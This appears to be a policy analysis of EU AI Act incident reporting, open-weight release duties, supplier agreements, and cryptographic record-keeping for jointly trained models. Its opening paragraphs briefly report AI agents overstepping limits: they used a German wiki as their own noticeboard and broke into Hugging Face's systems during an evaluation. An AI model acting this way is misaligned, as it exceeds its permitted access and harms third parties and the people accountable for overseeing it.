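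Most tests of the AI Act's reporting rules so far have involved general-purpose models. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as their own noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

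It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account shows a breach of fundamental-rights law. He suggests that the code of practice makes voluntary reporting easier, because under it a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code also requires signatories to consider near misses, a category not found in the Act, when they reassess their risks.

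In another case, the "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI had sent no formal report. The article presents this as a failure to follow the rules but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. In OpenAI's best-known incident of the year, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

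The Commission is still collecting basic facts. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. One possible difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, information that a working reporting system should already have provided. It also asked what the companies had changed since.

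These companies have lawyers, full logs and control over their models, yet which incidents they must report is still disputed. A coordinator of twelve hospitals or a volunteer team would probably find it harder to decide what to report. Writing down examples of reportable incidents before release would save time when the deadline is two days.

### What to ask of those who release open weights

Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of their ability to see how people use the model and to correct copies of it. People disagree about whether this should reduce developers' duties after release or increase their duties before it.

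The argument for reducing duties is that the law should not require the impossible. The 2026 amendment follows this idea in one narrow area. Its recital on the new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary framework from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends only "lightweight" monitoring for openly released specialised models, such as reading public feedback on GitHub and in forums. It acknowledges that developers cannot shut down systems that others build on released weights.

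Defenders of open release can also argue that it lets more people look for faults. Anyone can test the weights, compare versions and publish a fix, whereas outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

Critics reply that the developer chose to give up control and should not benefit from that choice. Because nobody can undo a release, these critics would require more testing beforehand or a period of access for selected users only. Outside testers may find a fault quickly, but they cannot make anyone install the fix. Partnership on AI's light approach also applies to models with narrow abilities, such as music generation, so it is weak support for treating a large language model the same way.

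The model's capability seems the best basis for settling much of this dispute. A small research model may need only a contact address and a list of known faults. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 applies whether or not the weights are public, and the provider should do before release whatever it can't do afterwards. The provider can still do some monitoring after release, because the code's suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, which don't require control over the copies.

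Clause 9.1 of CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider of a high-risk system to be able to trace each version to every business it has supplied. A project that lets anyone download such a system anonymously could not do this without at least asking for registration. The Act's definition of recall is easier to meet because it covers any measure "aiming to" take a system out of use, so a public warning might count even if some users ignore it. The project could also publish a signed list of withdrawn versions and have its software check it. Users could switch the check off, but it would warn those who had not heard about the fault.

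## Records and agreements between participants

The coordinator in case 2 answers to the authorities for training that took place on twelve hospitals' computers. Most of the evidence about that training exists only at the hospitals, and only if they recorded it at the time. The coordinator therefore needs a right to see the hospitals' records, which an agreement can grant, and a way to detect later changes to them, which cryptography can provide. The standards and the AI Act cover the agreement in some detail but leave the form of the records almost entirely to the parties.

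### Supplier clauses in the standards

If the coordinator runs the management system, the hospitals are its suppliers. Under clause 9.2 of CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, the criteria for choosing a supplier must reflect the likely effect of its data or services on the quality of the AI system, so a hospital with 40% of the scans deserves closer attention than one with 2%. The provider must also consider how well the supplier's own controls work, decide which checks it needs before it accepts a delivery, and keep records of those checks. A coordinator could rely on a hospital's practice of having two radiologists read every scan, but it would need some evidence that the second reading finds errors.

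The draft recommends that the provider tell suppliers which checks it intends to carry out on their premises, but giving notice does not give the provider a right to carry them out. If a hospital never agreed to inspections, the coordinator can do little more than refuse its updates.

Annex A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001 has three controls on outside parties. Under A.10.2, the organisation allocates responsibilities for the AI system's life cycle among itself, partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. A.10.3 requires a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI, and A.10.4 covers customers' expectations. The accompanying guidance recommends documenting every party and its role, including those that provide only data or only a model. This suits joint training better than clause 9.2, which is written for one buyer with suppliers.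 But the controls do not specify what the parties must tell one another.

### The AI Act's rule on written agreements

Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as consolidated in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Annex ZA of the draft does not list Article 25, so a provider could comply with clause 9.2 and still lack this agreement.

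The list in Article 25(4) does not mention data. A hospital that trains the model and returns an update probably supplies a service or a component, but one that only hands over its scans could argue that it supplies neither. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) still treats datasets as inputs. This fits the purpose of the rule, because a provider can't meet its duties on data without information about the data.

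The rule does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants therefore doesn't need an agreement with the developers of an open-source program it uses to convert CVs to plain text. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. If the company builds its tool on the volunteers' language model from case 3, the wording seems to require a written agreement with the core team, even though anyone can download the weights. This fits poorly with Article 53, under which the same team does not have to prepare documentation for companies that build on its model.

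Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A team that only publishes weights would then owe the company nothing under Article 25(4). He also thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. The Act contains neither limit. Members of the think tank that published the paper, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave it support or input. Companies that supply AI models would benefit from a narrower duty.

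Schnurr's practical argument is stronger. On a literal reading, every supplier gives information directly to the provider of the high-risk system, which would need a separate agreement with each of them. But he points out that a provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify or one that doesn't know its work is in use. He prefers a chain, in which each company gets information from its own supplier and passes it on. In case 2, the two arrangements are the same, because the coordinator deals with every hospital directly. In case 4, the chain would run from the system's provider to the company that merged the models, and then to the earlier developers. The chain fails wherever a company has merely downloaded a model, because there is no contract through which to pass a request.

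A supplier only has to provide information that is necessary for one of the provider's duties under the Act. Schnurr suggests that a provider may ask for more information when an input has a greater effect on the system's risks. He also suggests sharing more sensitive information through more restricted channels. A hospital could publish its protocol for checking scans, send its error rates to the coordinator in confidence, and show its internal audit reports only to an authority or a trusted inspector. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Suppliers have to rely on a recital for this protection in written agreements under paragraph 4, which is a good reason to include a confidentiality clause. The AI Office may also develop voluntary model contract terms.

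### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for any file, from a one-line note to a model of many gigabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in a scan gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone who has recorded a model's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy is identical.

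Hospitals can hash a dataset without revealing it. One method is to hash each scan, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. If a hospital with 3,000 scans gives the coordinator this final hash before an inspection, it can't quietly replace the scans the inspector asks to see. To confirm that a scan belongs to the dataset, the inspector needs the scan and at most twelve other hashes. Hashing alone may not hide the contents of a very small file. If a file contains only a patient's number and a yes or no, anyone who knows the number can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random value to each file before hashing.

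A digital signature connects a hash to the holder of a secret key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest methods, a hospital publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the hash of its record is 4, the signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

Anyone can check it with the published numbers:

16³ mod 33 = 4

If someone changes the record so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the forgery is obvious. The secret number in this example is easy to work out because 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to find their factors in a reasonable time.

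### Bills of materials, build records and signed models

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has fields for an AI model's training, limitations and test results, and others for a dataset's size, collection and known biases. It can also link a model to its training datasets. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, can attach a model card to a model and list the models it descends from. In case 4, the company that merges two models could use that list to name both and give their hashes.

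Both formats describe a finished model better than they describe the hundreds of training rounds that produced it, and neither can ensure that an entry is true. CEN-CENELEC's draft mentions a software bill of materials only in a note, as an example of evidence that helps trace a version.

Software developers use in-toto to check that each step in producing software was carried out as planned. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs must become the inputs of later steps. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hospitals' plan could require that the dataset used for training has the same hash as the dataset that passed the local check. If a hospital adds 200 unchecked scans after the check, the hashes differ and verification fails. Torres-Arias and colleagues (2019) compared the method with 30 known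 attacks on software supply chains and concluded that it would have prevented most of them. Those were attacks on ordinary software, though, where the people signing the steps usually want the product to be sound.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades records of how software was built. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted service produces and signs it, so the developer can't simply write it by hand. At level 3, the service also prevents the people whose work it records from accessing the signing key. A hospital that trains on its own server, or a volunteer who trains on a home computer, controls both the work and the record, so an auditor should probably treat their records as level 1 at most, unless protected hardware produced them.

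The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The program hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so that users can confirm they received exactly what the publisher signed. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue this way the same year. This shows that signing works for a large publisher of finished models, which is much easier than having twelve hospitals sign an update every round.

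### A record for one round of training

Suppose the hospitals in case 2 are in training round 41. Hospital 7 trains the shared model on its own scans and sends the coordinator an update with the following record. All the details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Hospital 7's record |
|---|---|
| Dataset identifier | Lung scans, version 3; 3,000 scans; hash 9c41… |
| Local check results | Common protocol 2.1; 3,012 scans examined, 12 excluded because the diagnosis was missing |
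| Starting model | Shared model 40; hash 5be0… |
| Software version | Training program 1.8; hash 77d2…; settings attached |
| Resulting update | Hash e8a3… |
| Signature | Made with hospital 7's key over all the entries above |

The coordinator checks the signature and calculates the hash of the update it received. It then writes its own record of the round. All twelve hospitals sent an update, but the coordinator left out hospital 3's because that hospital had started from model 39 by mistake. The other eleven used a total of 40,000 scans, 3,000 of them from hospital 7, so hospital 7's update had an influence of 7.5%. The result is model 41 (hash c27f…). The coordinator signs the record and sends a copy to every hospital.

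Each hospital's record for round 42 contains the hash of model 41, the starting model for that round. If the coordinator later changed model 41 to hide an error, the hash of its version would no longer match the hash in the signed records at twelve hospitals. The records therefore protect the hospitals from a dishonest coordinator, as well as the coordinator from dishonest hospitals.

| Auditor's question | Can the records answer it? |
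|---|---|
| Which hospitals contributed to model 41, and how much influence did each have? | Yes |
| Did the coordinator combine the updates as it reported? | Yes, if it kept the updates and the auditor repeats the calculation |
| Is the version on a doctor's computer the one the coordinator approved? | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Which later versions could a faulty dataset have affected? | Yes, by following the starting models from round to round |
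| Did hospital 7 really train on the dataset it named? | Not without repeating the training at the hospital |
| Are the diagnoses correct, and may the hospital use the scans? | No |

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same eleven updates in a different order can change the last digit of a weight and therefore the entire hash. To help others repeat its calculation, the coordinator should record the order in which it added the updates and the version of the software it used.

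If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the coordinator can confirm only that the sum of their updates is correct. Hospital 7 could keep its own unmasked update for an auditor, who would compare the update's hash with the one in the record. But the update may be personal data, in which case the hospital could not keep it indefinitely.

### What a signature does not prove

Suppose hospital 7 adds a statement that two radiologists confirmed every diagnosis, but the second radiologist was busy and approved the whole list without opening a scan. The hospital's data manager signs the record in good faith. The record's hash matches and its signature is valid, but the statement is false. If an inspector later finds the errors, the signature helps to establish which hospital made the statement, but the coordinator could not have used it to detect that the statement was false.

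A valid signature proves only that someone used the hospital's key. That person could be a contractor who copied it or a former employee who still has access. The hospital could also write a record in December and date it May. The coordinator can prevent this by requiring the record with each update and noting when it arrives, or the parties can use an independent time-stamping service.

Records can also be incomplete. Hospital 7's record lists the 12 scans it excluded, because the common protocol requires this. It does not mention patients whose scans never entered the file, for example because an older clinic in the same hospital still keeps them on another system. An auditor would have to ask about such patients.

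### What the agreement should settle

Because records can be false or incomplete, the coordinator needs a contractual right to question and correct them. The hospitals could, for example, agree to the following terms.

| Matter | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Release decisions | The coordinator decides when to release a version, under its own name; a hospital can object within ten days if it has found a fault in its data |
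| Access for auditors | An inspector may visit each hospital once a year, and at any time after a serious incident; patient records stay in the building |
| Incident notices | A hospital tells the coordinator about possible serious harm within 24 hours |
| Departure of a participant | The hospital deletes unreleased versions but keeps its training records for ten years |
| Correction of the model | The coordinator can order a hospital to relabel scans; every hospital stops using a withdrawn version within a day |

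The 24-hour deadline leaves the coordinator most of the time it has for reporting to an authority. The ten-year retention period matches Article 18 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Without a retention period, a hospital that leaves after two years could delete the only evidence about its part of the training.

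A hospital's departure is harder to handle, because the coordinator can't simply subtract its contribution from the weights. Once an update is part of the shared model, every hospital's later training builds on it. Suppose hospital 7 joined in round 10 and leaves after round 100. To remove its influence completely, the coordinator would have to return to the version before round 10 and have the other hospitals repeat 91 rounds. The agreement should therefore state whether past contributions stay in the model after an ordinary departure, and who pays for retraining if a hospital turns out to have had no right to use its data.

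### Agreements and schemes in use

Many EU-funded research projects base their contracts on DESCA, a model consortium agreement developed by research organisations and companies. It covers voting, confidentiality, publications and partners who leave, but it needs changes for a jointly trained model. Under one of its options for jointly owned results, each owner may license the result to outsiders if it gives the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation. If the weights count as a joint result, a single hospital could license the diagnostic model to a company while the others still considered it unsafe. The coordinator should exclude this option or make an exception for the weights.

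The MELLODDY project came closer to the hospitals' situation. Between 2019 and 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies trained shared models for drug discovery without showing one another their confidential data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof et al., 2022) reports that the platform turned the partners' roles into technical permissions, which the partners administered in a decentralised way. Unlike a clause on paper, these permissions stop even an employee who has never read the agreement from starting an unauthorised training run. The ten competitors completed the project, which is good evidence that such rules are workable, but it doesn't show whether the rules would have exposed a partner that supplied careless labels.

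European standards bodies are also working on rules for data spaces, where organisations share data under a common rulebook. iTeh Standards' *Quality framework for internal data governance for participants in data spaces* describes one draft standard, prEN 18352. The draft includes processes for writing the rulebook, managing data-sharing contracts, and admitting and releasing participants. It separates the roles of governing body, data provider, data user, technology provider and rights holder. The hospitals could use much of this structure.

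An assessment against the draft rates an organisation's processes at one of six capability levels, based on evidence of how the organisation behaves in the data space. A coordinator could use these levels when choosing hospitals. However, the draft isn't specific to AI, and its table of contents lists no separate process for jointly trained weights. Its public enquiry closed in May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives a publication date of May 2027, so nobody has used the finished standard yet.

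### Contracts with anonymous volunteers

The hospital example is a good argument that contracts and records are enough for joint training. The contract gives the coordinator a right to information, the records contain it, and each hospital has a reason to be truthful because it could otherwise lose money or reputation. If there are doubts, an inspector can visit.

With anonymous volunteers, the last two parts of this argument fail. A volunteer can click "I agree" under terms of use and sign every update. In a run like Covenant-72B, participants already act through accounts on a blockchain, so the team can easily tell which account sent an update. But the team doesn't know whom to sue or where to send an inspector. If it bans the account, the same person can open another.

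A defender of contracts could reply that volunteers should pay a deposit, which they lose if the team catches them cheating. Suppose a volunteer gains *g* by faking a task, the chance of detection is *p*, and the deposit is *d*. If he cares only about money and forfeits the gain when caught, the deposit deters him when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

If the team repeats 5% of the tasks, *d* must be more than 19 times *g*. For a task that pays $10, the deposit would have to be over $190, which might deter students with one graphics card even if professional contributors might accept it.

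Deposits can deter people from skipping computation they were paid to do, because repeating the work exposes them. Deposits are nearly useless against false statements about data. If a volunteer trains on private letters that he had no right to copy and sends only updates, the team has almost no chance of finding out. Because *p* is close to zero, no realistic deposit is large enough. A deposit would also do little to stop somebody who wants to damage the model and is willing to lose the money.

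A core team can keep a perfect record of what it received from each account even if it doesn't identify its contributors or restrict them to shared data. If a company wants to build a high-risk system on the model and asks for the written agreement under Article 25(4), the team can promise to hand over that record but can't vouch for the truth of what the volunteers told it.
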